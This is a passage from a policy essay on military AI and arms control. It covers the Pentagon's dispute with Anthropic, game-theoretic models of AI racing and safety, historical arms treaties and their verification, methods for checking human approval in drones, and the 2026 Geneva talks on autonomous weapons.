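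By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the change was nearly complete for classified work. Anthropic had ties to the military before the dispute. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), based on records The Intercept obtained by suing, describes a close relationship between the military and all four companies.

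Some people at the rival companies disagreed with their employers' choices. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington court case. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed another.

### A model of racing and safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to show how competition can make developers less careful. In their model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

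A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the most skilled team is usually too far ahead for rivals to catch up by cutting safety.

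The solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

| What each team knows | Winner's level of safety (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even its own | μ/(ne) |
| Only its own capability | c/(ne − e + 1) |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the next team |

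Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0 and that enmity is 0.5. The leader's advantage is 0.2, so it chooses safety of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. To overtake, the other team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the other team has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the other team could win with safety just below 0.4. That would be better than the 0.3 it would get from letting the leader win, so the leader's extra caution would give the other team a reason to overtake.

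If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, even though neither team's technology has changed. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would bring safety back to 0.4.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
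| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity add danger here, and so does more information, which surprised the three researchers. Teams that know the race is close cut safety to win it, while teams that know nothing can act only on average odds. However, a third team can make the outcome slightly safer if enmity is very low and each team knows only its own capability, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two.

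### How well the model fits the dispute

If the teams in the model are the United States and China, Hegseth's willingness to accept imperfect alignment looks like a choice of less safety. But he also said that the United States was ahead, and in the model a larger lead allows more safety. His strategy would fit the model only if he thought that the lead was small or that a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster.

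The race model fits the competition between AI companies better in one respect. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's concerns because other suppliers were available, much as extra teams in the model put cautious teams at a greater disadvantage. Yet Anthropic's limits restricted what customers could do with Claude without making it less capable, and Hegseth admired Claude even as he threatened Anthropic. A military contract also does not end the race, since the Pentagon can use several suppliers and replace them later.

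The model also leaves out the government's power to punish a cautious team. Losing the Pentagon's agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted evidence that the full set of measures could have cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Another company that wanted similar limits would now have to consider that larger loss, whether or not it feared its competitors.

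It is less clear that belief in a race with another country caused the conflict. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China or a race when they announced the measures against Anthropic. They accused the company of being ideological and of trying to control the military. The January strategy places the order on "any lawful use" under a heading that rejects "utopian idealism", not in the passage on speed. The Pentagon had accepted the same limits in 2025, when it already regarded China as a rival.

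Belief in a race clearly shaped Hegseth's orders to deploy models faster and waive requirements. It was probably only one reason the Pentagon opposed the two contract limits, along with the argument over authority and, if Lin is right, a wish to make an example of a critic. Removing a limit from a contract does not mean that the military has used a model in the way the limit forbade.

### Whether race talk makes itself true

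Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. Such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, make cooperation harder and increase the risk of conflict. In the safety model's terms, it raises enmity.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race metaphor can create a security dilemma as well as describe one, because each country treats the other's faster investment as proof that the race is real.

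Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the winner would gain much. Unlike the space race, which ended with the Moon landing, military AI has no clear end point, and knowledge spreads quickly. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release still showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek produced its own reasoning model four months later. They concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing experience that are hard to copy.

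*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the claim that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri argues that the claim makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow innovation substantially, and the lead makes the country safer, and he rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty, and weaker oversight makes it easier for enemies to misuse the technology. If every country drops its rules because the others might, all of them end up less safe.

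Hegseth's strategy is good evidence that race talk can change a government's own behaviour, since he based specific orders on it. There is less evidence that it changes the rival's behaviour. China's military AI programme is years older than the strategy and has domestic causes too. Arbel and Tokson say only that policymakers "might" be constructing the threat. They cite drones in Ukraine that pick their own targets as an example of racing states handing too much authority to machines, but such attacks still appear to be rare. Abiri's figures measure the performance of AI systems in general, which is a poor guide to how well either army uses them.

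### The case for racing

Supporters of racing can accept much of this and still argue that stopping would be worse. China wants military AI for reasons that American restraint would not remove, such as its claim to Taiwan. If the United States slowed down alone, China could continue and might take the lead. This argument is stronger because knowledge spreads quickly, so a leader that pauses may lose its advantage within months.

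A lead in military AI may also prevent war. A government that expects to lose a war has a strong reason not to start one, so a US lead might deter an attack on Taiwan. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a related debate in which one side argued that a decisive advantage could matter so much that the United States cannot wait for proper legislation, and that an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. The other side replied that speed and innovation do not produce security by themselves.

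The safety model also offers some support for racing, because a larger lead lets the leading team be more careful. A country that cares about safety therefore has a reason to stay ahead. But a lead improves safety only if the country uses it to take more care, and Hegseth proposed using America's lead to move even faster.

Deterrence similarly depends on reliable weapons. A weapon that fails unpredictably may not frighten an enemy, and it may endanger the forces that use it. Arbel and Tokson point out that a very large lead could even provoke an attack if a rival feared it would soon be unable to defend itself. The argument for a lead is therefore strongest for reliable systems that protect forces or improve intelligence, and weakest for weapons that a military fields before testing them properly.

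The case for racing does not require a government to give up every limit. The United States could compete hard in chips, sensors and drones while keeping a person in charge of decisions to kill, and a ban on mass surveillance of Americans would hardly help China's army. The limit on autonomous weapons is harder to defend in this way, because a machine that acts without waiting for a person may win some engagements. A government might accept that disadvantage if its rival did too, but it would need a way to verify that the rival had kept its word.

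## How earlier arms races were limited, and what AI changes

Rival states have often tried to limit their weapons and have sometimes succeeded, even while preparing to fight each other. The leading military powers met to discuss arms control in 17 different years between 1874 and 1938, according to Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). Some of these meetings produced nothing, and some of the agreements collapsed once war began. Those that lasted, like the later nuclear treaties, did so mostly where each side could tell what the other was doing, which is much harder with military AI.

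### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning more battleships. President Woodrow Wilson had proposed more than 50 new first-line ships, which would have taken the American fleet past the British, according to the U.S. Navy. Voters did not want them, and Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, saw that limiting arms would be popular. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw reason to negotiate because a treaty would also shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

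The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The five powers also agreed not to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, apart from strengthening their decks for small guns.

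No inspectors checked the limits on battleships, which took years to build, usually in open yards where spies and newspaper reporters could see them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that the British Admiralty considered inspection unnecessary for this reason. A country might have hidden a few extra tons, but the Admiralty thought that too small a violation to matter.

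The limits held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, while other kinds of arming continued. They also pushed navies towards aircraft carriers, a newer weapon, because each country could convert two ships it would otherwise have scrapped into large carriers. Two of the Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, began as capital ships.

Japan renounced the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, according to EBSCO's *International Conference on Naval Limitation Begins*. At a conference in London in 1936, the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that added an exchange of information about shipbuilding, but it did not bind Japan. A historian cited by the U.S. Naval Institute argues that the naval race that followed ended at Pearl Harbor. Better verification would not have saved the Washington treaty, since Japan left it openly.

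### American and Soviet nuclear weapons

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Americans wanted to inspect Soviet missile and space facilities, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. In 1972 the two governments limited their missiles in the SALT I agreement, which required no inspections because each side could count the other's launchers from space.

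Researchers disagree about what had changed. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the rockets had changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. By 1971 its missiles stood in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres, so American analysts could easily tell the two apart. Satellites improved over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

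A second agreement in 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted missile defences and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses it to argue that successful treaties have served several aims at once. As at Washington in 1922, the parties did not need to share a motive. Some of the treaty's supporters wanted disarmament, others wanted stability, and others hoped for an advantage over the Soviet Union.

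The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was harder to check. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, many of which were moved by truck and could escape satellites. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty opened far fewer sites to inspection. A sensor at one missile factory could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

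The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START had limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads since 2011. Russia stopped taking part in that treaty's transparency measures in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, and the treaty expired in February 2026. During the decades of negotiated limits, the number of warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 to about 12,000, although much of the decline was due to the end of the Cold War.

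### Chemical and biological weapons

Efforts to ban poison gas began before anyone had used it on a large scale. In 1899 several powers agreed not to fire projectiles filled with gas. In the First World War Germany exploited a gap in the wording by releasing gas from canisters. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it had no inspectors and left states free to keep stocks. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would stop obeying it if an enemy broke it.

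That threat of retaliation probably did more than the law to keep gas off the battlefields of the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth point out that Germany killed with gas on a vast scale during the war but never used it against a power that could retaliate with gas. Syria's government likewise used gas against its own people, who could not retaliate.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possessing chemical weapons as well as using them, and required inspections to check compliance. Chemical companies pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets, but the system worked well enough for member states to destroy the stocks they had declared. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stocks in 2023.

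The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans possession of biological weapons but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. Decades of talks have failed to add inspections. Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons for this failure, all of which also apply to AI: the work involves private companies as well as governments, laboratories all over the world can do it, and most of it has peaceful uses.

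### The landmine treaty

By the mid-1990s many governments wanted to ban anti-personnel mines, which go on killing civilians long after a war ends. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so any state could block a ban there, and in 1996 its members agreed only on restrictions. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate separately. They adopted a complete ban in 1997, and more than 160 countries eventually joined, though not the United States, Russia or China.

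The mine ban treaty has no routine inspections. Members report on the destruction of their stocks, and campaigners and other governments watch for violations. Scharre and Lamberth note that the drafters of this seemingly simple ban put its complicated exceptions into the definitions. It covers mines that go off when a person steps on them or comes near, but not those that a soldier fires by remote control. The treaty therefore permits a Claymore mine with a firing switch but bans the same mine with a tripwire. A very similar rule for drones would allow a drone with a human operator but ban the same drone without one.

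Russia has used mines on a large scale in Ukraine, and five countries that border Russia or its ally Belarus have left the mine-ban treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five countries had given up a defensive weapon that their most likely enemy had kept. Ukraine, also a member, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not let a country at war complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends.

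Leaving the consensus process let supporters of a landmine ban write a stronger treaty than Russia or the United States would have accepted. But the treaty gave its members no assurance that the armies they feared most would also give up mines. Although some members have withdrawn, the ban has not failed, since most remain and have destroyed tens of millions of mines. The withdrawals do suggest, however, that a ban on autonomous weapons without the major military powers would be weakest among the states with the most reason to want such weapons.

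### Why inspection is hard to accept

If arms races waste money, two rivals should both gain by agreeing to spend less, but they seldom do. Fear of cheating is only part of the reason, because a state could prove its good faith by opening its bases and factories to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that states usually refuse because inspectors who can see enough to confirm that a state isn't cheating can also see how to attack it.

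Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in Iraq after 1991, even though he had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. He kept inspectors out of his palaces and the offices of his security service, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also guarded his life. He had reason to fear that inspections would endanger him, because the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him and the CIA had placed spies in inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

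States may also oppose inspections to hide weakness. In the early 1930s the British government opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies Britain had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

Coe and Vaynman express the problem in a model of two states, one of which might secretly arm. If future gains count as much as present ones, an agreement can hold without inspectors when:

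[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k, succeeds with probability λ, and brings a gain of G if it succeeds. On the left, S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if it fails and the rival detects it. The rival detects a failed attempt with probability τ.

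Suppose the states are dividing something worth 100. Without an agreement, each ends up with 45, and their conflict destroys the other 10. A secret attempt to arm costs 1 and has a one-in-five chance of raising the cheater's share to 80, a gain of 35, so the temptation to cheat is 0.2 × 35 − 1 = 6. If the rival detects half of the failed attempts, the cheater has a 60 percent chance of losing a reward of 10, and this expected loss of 6 is just enough to deter it. If the rival detects only 30 percent, the expected loss falls to 4.4 and the agreement fails.

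Inspectors might raise detection to 90 percent and the expected loss to 9.2. But suppose they also learn the inspected state's weak points, so that the rival could expect 60 from an attack. The inspected state won't accept less than the 45 it could get without an agreement, which leaves the rival at most 55. The rival would do better to attack, so the inspected state has good reason to keep the inspectors out.

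Neutral inspectors could ease the problem if both sides trusted them. Better satellites could also help by reducing the need for visits. Equipment like the INF sensor, which checks for one thing and reveals little else, could help too.

### How hard a weapon is to recognise

Vaynman and Volpe extend this argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily an outsider can distinguish the military version, and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. States need closer inspections when the two versions look alike, and those inspections expose more secrets when the technology is widespread. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of which moved from one group to another as they developed.

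| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish from civilian versions | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with several kinds of checking | Warships, combat aircraft: agreements checked by spies or limited inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

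They call the bottom right-hand group the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons are an example. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a further agreement on missiles, but in the same period they failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't one. The same two governments held both sets of talks in the same year, so bad relations alone cannot explain why only one succeeded.

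Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. They argue that inspectors will be able to tell military AI from civilian AI only by reading the code, which may reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. The argument is persuasive, but only five cases in their data fall in the dead zone, and they did not include AI among the technologies they tested. Drones and cyber weapons are also extremely useful, which could explain the lack of agreements on them just as well as any difficulty in checking compliance.

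Scharre and Lamberth argue that whether states limit a weapon depends most on how useful it is. States give up weapons whose horror seems to outweigh their military value, and many successful bans cover weapons that were not very effective. Limits are also more likely to succeed if the rule is simple, few countries need to agree, and each fears that its rivals will respond to a violation in kind. Complete bans have lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Attempts to restrict submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities failed once obeying them became a military disadvantage in wartime.

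All these conditions assume that the rivals want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that this willingness must come before any work on verification, and that it seems to be missing today. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further and argues that Russia and China want to overturn the stability that the United States hopes to preserve. In Coe and Vaynman's model, however, an agreement can work even with a hostile rival if monitoring is good enough, because neither side then has to trust the other. An article in War on the Rocks also finds that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. The Washington treaty and SALT I support that view.

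### What AI changes

Scharre and Lamberth argue that because AI is a general-purpose technology, a treaty banning all its military uses would be like a nineteenth-century treaty against using industry in war. But states did regulate particular industrial products, such as poison gas and exploding bullets, so they might be able to regulate particular uses of AI.

Any rule limiting military AI would have to deal with three properties of software. First, it is easy to copy. Dismantling a missile reduces a country's arsenal, but deleting a targeting program doesn't if the country keeps another copy. Second, inspectors can't see software from outside a weapon, so a drone that waits for an operator's command can look identical to one that chooses its own targets. Third, a government can change software quickly. A country that broke the Washington treaty needed years to finish a battleship, which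 gave its rivals time to respond, but a country could load different code onto its drones the day after they passed inspection.

Coe and Vaynman designed their model for slower forms of arming, but it gives a reason to think speed matters. In the example above, suppose faster arming raises the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds from 20% to 90%. The temptation to cheat then rises from 6 to 30.5, while the reward for complying is still at most 10, so the agreement would fail even if every failed attempt were detected.

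The result also depends on how much the cheater gains. If autonomous software raised the cheater's share by only 5 instead of 35, the temptation would be 3.5 and the agreement could survive. States may therefore be able to accept the risk of quick, secret cheating where the software gives only a small advantage. Even here, the model is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the rival finds out immediately when an attempt to arm succeeds. A country could hide its drones' new abilities until it used them, and perhaps afterwards.

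### Inspecting a drone for human approval

A treaty might require a person to approve every attack by an armed drone. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) describes how an inspector might check a drone's compliance without seeing all of its software.

The parties first agree which parts of the drone the inspector may examine. The system that releases the weapon is open to inspection, while the fuel controls, the sensors and the operating system can stay secret. The inspector assumes that AI may be running anywhere in the secret parts. She then reads the release system's code and traces every source it accepts commands from. If an order to fire could come from a secret part of the drone, she cannot confirm that a person is in control. If it can come only through a checkpoint that accepts orders from the human operator, the drone passes. The checkpoint might still let a navigation program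 supply the target's coordinates, as long as it blocks any order to fire from that program.

Before leaving, the inspector records a cryptographic hash of the code, a short string of characters that a mathematical function calculates from it. The function reduces the Book of Genesis to 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the text would produce a completely different string. The hash does not reveal the code, but at the next visit the inspector can calculate it again and see whether the code has changed. Mittelsteadt also suggests attaching a device that monitors the faint radiation from the drone's electronics, which might change if the drone ran different software.

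Such an inspection could provide useful evidence about a large drone that carries missiles, but an owner could still cheat. It could load new code after the visit and restore the old version before the next one. It could also leave the drone unchanged and have a program in the control station send the approvals, so the inspector would have to examine the station too. Even an honest owner might show an enemy how to jam or hijack the release system by opening it to inspection, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

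Small attack drones like those used in Ukraine are harder still. They attack by flying into the target rather than releasing a missile, so the navigation software could not stay secret. The parties could instead require a fuse that arms the warhead only after a signal from the operator. Under jamming, though, the operator would have to send the signal before losing contact, and the drone might then hit something else. The treaty would have to specify whether locking on to a target a kilometre away counts as approving the attack.

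Checking drones for specialised AI chips would not solve this. Mittelsteadt expects large autonomous drones to need such chips but accepts that small ones may run on ordinary processors. Also, a drone that uses AI only to navigate, or to follow a target its operator has chosen, might contain the same chip as one that chooses its own targets.

The number of drones is a smaller obstacle to inspection than the timing. Inspecting 1 percent of the 7 million drones that Ukraine planned for 2026, for an hour each, would take 70,000 hours, or the work of about 35 full-time inspectors for a year. Inspecting them at the right time would be much harder, because soldiers can install new software near the front and may use the drone days later.

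An inspector could prove some violations more easily than compliance. If a recovered drone has no modem, as with some of Russia's V2Us, no operator could have approved its target after launch. Finding a modem wouldn't prove compliance, because the drone might have attacked without using it.

Mittelsteadt offers these methods as ideas for engineers to develop and says further research must establish whether they would work. Five years later, Fujimoto and Benz wrote that AI still had nothing comparable to the physical measurements inspectors used for nuclear weapons. Researchers are trying to explain how AI models work internally, but their methods do not yet give results that experts from rival countries would all accept.

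### Limits on things others can see

Verification need not be perfect to be useful. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, wanted it to reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. By that standard, verification could miss a few illegal drones if it reliably detected a large autonomous force. A treaty could also leave software unregulated and limit something easier to observe.

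| What an agreement could limit | How others might check | What states have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of large weapons | Satellites, spies, inspectors | Used for warships and nuclear missiles |
| Size, range or payload | Measurements, observed tests | Used for warships and missiles |
| Attacks on people without human approval | Wreckage, video, witnesses | The 1925 gas ban limited use, but gas is easier to identify afterwards |
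| AI control of nuclear launch | Almost no outside means | Unverified pledges only |
| Missing or altered records of human decisions | Sealed logs, opened after an incident | No major arms treaty relies on them |
| Computing power | Chip sales, data centre inspections | Export controls, but no arms treaty |

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they use AI. This would be easier to verify than a ban on autonomy. The INF Treaty banned missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones for a similar reason, because checking which type a missile carried would have been harder. But a ban on all small armed drones would include the piloted ones that Ukraine's defence depends on, so it would be much harder to persuade armies to accept it.

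Countries would give up less by accepting limits on range or payload, and such limits would work better for the large drones used against cities than for the small ones used at the front. A country that built thousands of long-range drones would need factories, launch sites and stores that satellites might find. But a limit on numbers would not stop the country from making the permitted drones autonomous.

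Records of human decisions could help after a suspicious attack. Fujimoto and Benz list logs among the things states might agree to share. A military could record who approved each strike, what that person saw and when, then give a neutral body only a hash of the record. If someone later questioned the strike, the military could open the record, and the hash would show whether anyone had altered it. Opening one record would reveal less than a general inspection, but it would not prove that the original entry was true or that the officer who approved the strike had thought about the decision.

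### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch

AI control of nuclear weapons is perhaps the most dangerous military use of AI, and Scharre and Lamberth accept that an adversary probably could not observe it. But states have a strong reason of their own to avoid it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a false alarm and did not pass it on. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. A machine that followed the procedure might have passed the warning on, leaving the Soviet leadership minutes to decide whether to go to nuclear war.

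In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use game theory to show when this sort of self-interest is enough to prevent a race. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 percent risk of losing control of the AI, which would be catastrophic for both. If the states fear that less than losing the race, both race. If they fear it more, both may prefer to pause but worry that the other will cheat, so trust and verification matter. If they fear it enough, each does better to pause whatever the other does.

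The model is about superintelligence, so its results do not transfer directly to weapons. But automated nuclear launch resembles the model's last case, because a false alarm could destroy both the country that automated the decision and its rival. Small autonomous drones are closer to the first case, because a malfunction mostly harms the people nearby, while an army that refuses to use such drones may be at a disadvantage.

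### Chips and data centres

Large data centres resemble battleships in some ways, because they are expensive and take a long time to build. They also use a lot of electricity, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. If a dangerous military system needed enormous computing power, states might be able to limit it by monitoring chips and data centres instead of code.

Governments have already tested part of this idea. In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan. It could do this because the factories used American equipment. The broader controls that followed have slowed China's military AI programme without stopping it. But the United States imposed those controls on China, and the two countries have not tried an agreement in which each limits its own computing and lets the other check.

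Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting computing power only for military AI, which would leave most of the economy alone. They hypothesise that computing power is a better guide to danger in military systems than in AI generally, and they ask for research to test this. The hypothesis is least convincing for small drones, whose cheap guidance modules can run trained software without a data centre. It is more plausible for the large language models that now help plan campaigns.

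Because the same data centre can do civilian and military work, inspectors would struggle to enforce a purely military limit. States could avoid this problem by limiting all large data centres. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention that between the world wars, the powers could in theory have made limits on mechanised armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles. The economic cost was too high, and a general limit on computing would probably meet the same objection.

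### Agreements without full verification

Some agreements have worked with no formal verification. Scharre and Lamberth's examples include the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. They find that whether an agreement is legally binding makes little difference to its success. States have broken treaties and kept informal understandings, depending on what they expected their rivals to do.

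Vaynman and Volpe therefore recommend that governments manage how states use AI instead of trying to limit who has it. Navies might agree on how far unmanned ships must stay from other vessels, or on a signal that an armed drone must give before it fires. Anyone nearby could see whether a ship obeyed, whatever software it used. But other states would learn of a violation only after it happened. That may be tolerable for a near-collision at sea, but it would be too late for a surprise attack by thousands of drones.

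Rules of this kind depend on each side's ability to tell a deliberate violation from an accident. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to retaliate. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed German cities in response, and the restraint ended. An autonomous weapon could make the same kind of mistake, and its owner might not be able to explain why. Fujimoto and Benz worry that a government in that position could not convince its rival that the attack was unintended, or promise that it would not happen again.

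## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have never begun to negotiate a treaty. On 21 November 2026 the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on these weapons in 2027 and 2028. They have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding.

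The talks do not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, so even a strong treaty would leave much of military AI unregulated. Such a treaty could still slow the competition for speed that pushes people out of decisions, if the competing states joined it.

### The consensus rule

The CCW dates from 1980. Its members share a set of general rules and add protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. They agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. A review conference in 2016 created the group of governmental experts that has done most of the work since, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025).

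CCW members can adopt a text only if none of them objects. This keeps the major military powers in the talks, because they know that nobody can outvote them. It also lets any one of the 128 members stop the other 127 from starting work on a treaty. A government that dislikes a proposal can stall it without rejecting it outright by asking for one more change each time the others give way.

The CCW has made no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). This is true of limits on weapons themselves, which were last added in 1995 and 1996, but a 2003 protocol covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

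In 2023 the members asked the expert group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group met for 30 days over the next three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into a single draft and revised it as the talks went on.

### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

Most states that want a treaty favour banning autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully and limiting how armies use the others. A drone that searched a crowded city for anyone holding a rifle would probably fall under the ban, because it could not reliably tell a fighter from a policeman. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would stay legal, perhaps with limits on where it operates and for how long.

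The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, would ban more. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on the rest. The ban would cover even a weapon that attacked only enemy soldiers and never made a mistake. It rests on the moral view that a machine should not decide to kill a person. It would also be new law, whereas a ban on weapons that cannot obey the existing rules would mostly restate what the law already forbids.

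### The September text

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after in den Bosch "stopped the clock" to extend the last day. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

For the first time, the members agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, in den Bosch explained that the final version depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but did not adopt them.

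The description leaves out attacks on a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation. It covers weapons that are given only a category of target and pick the individual objects. On this reading, it would not cover a drone that can only follow the truck its pilot has locked on to, but it would cover one that can find and hit any tank in an area. It would also cover many existing missile defences, so a treaty would not necessarily ban every weapon that fits the description.

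The rest of the text confirms that the law of war applies to these weapons and calls for "control and human judgment" to ensure that armies obey it. It also covers ways to reduce risk and who is responsible when something goes wrong. In den Bosch called the text "a monumental result" when he presented it to a preparatory meeting a week later, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

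To reach agreement, In den Bosch removed one paragraph because some delegations thought the word "shall" implied a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have, as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama said the text lacked practical guidance on human control. France listed open questions, including whether an army must review a weapon's legality again after modifying it, and how far a system may change the parameters of its own mission.

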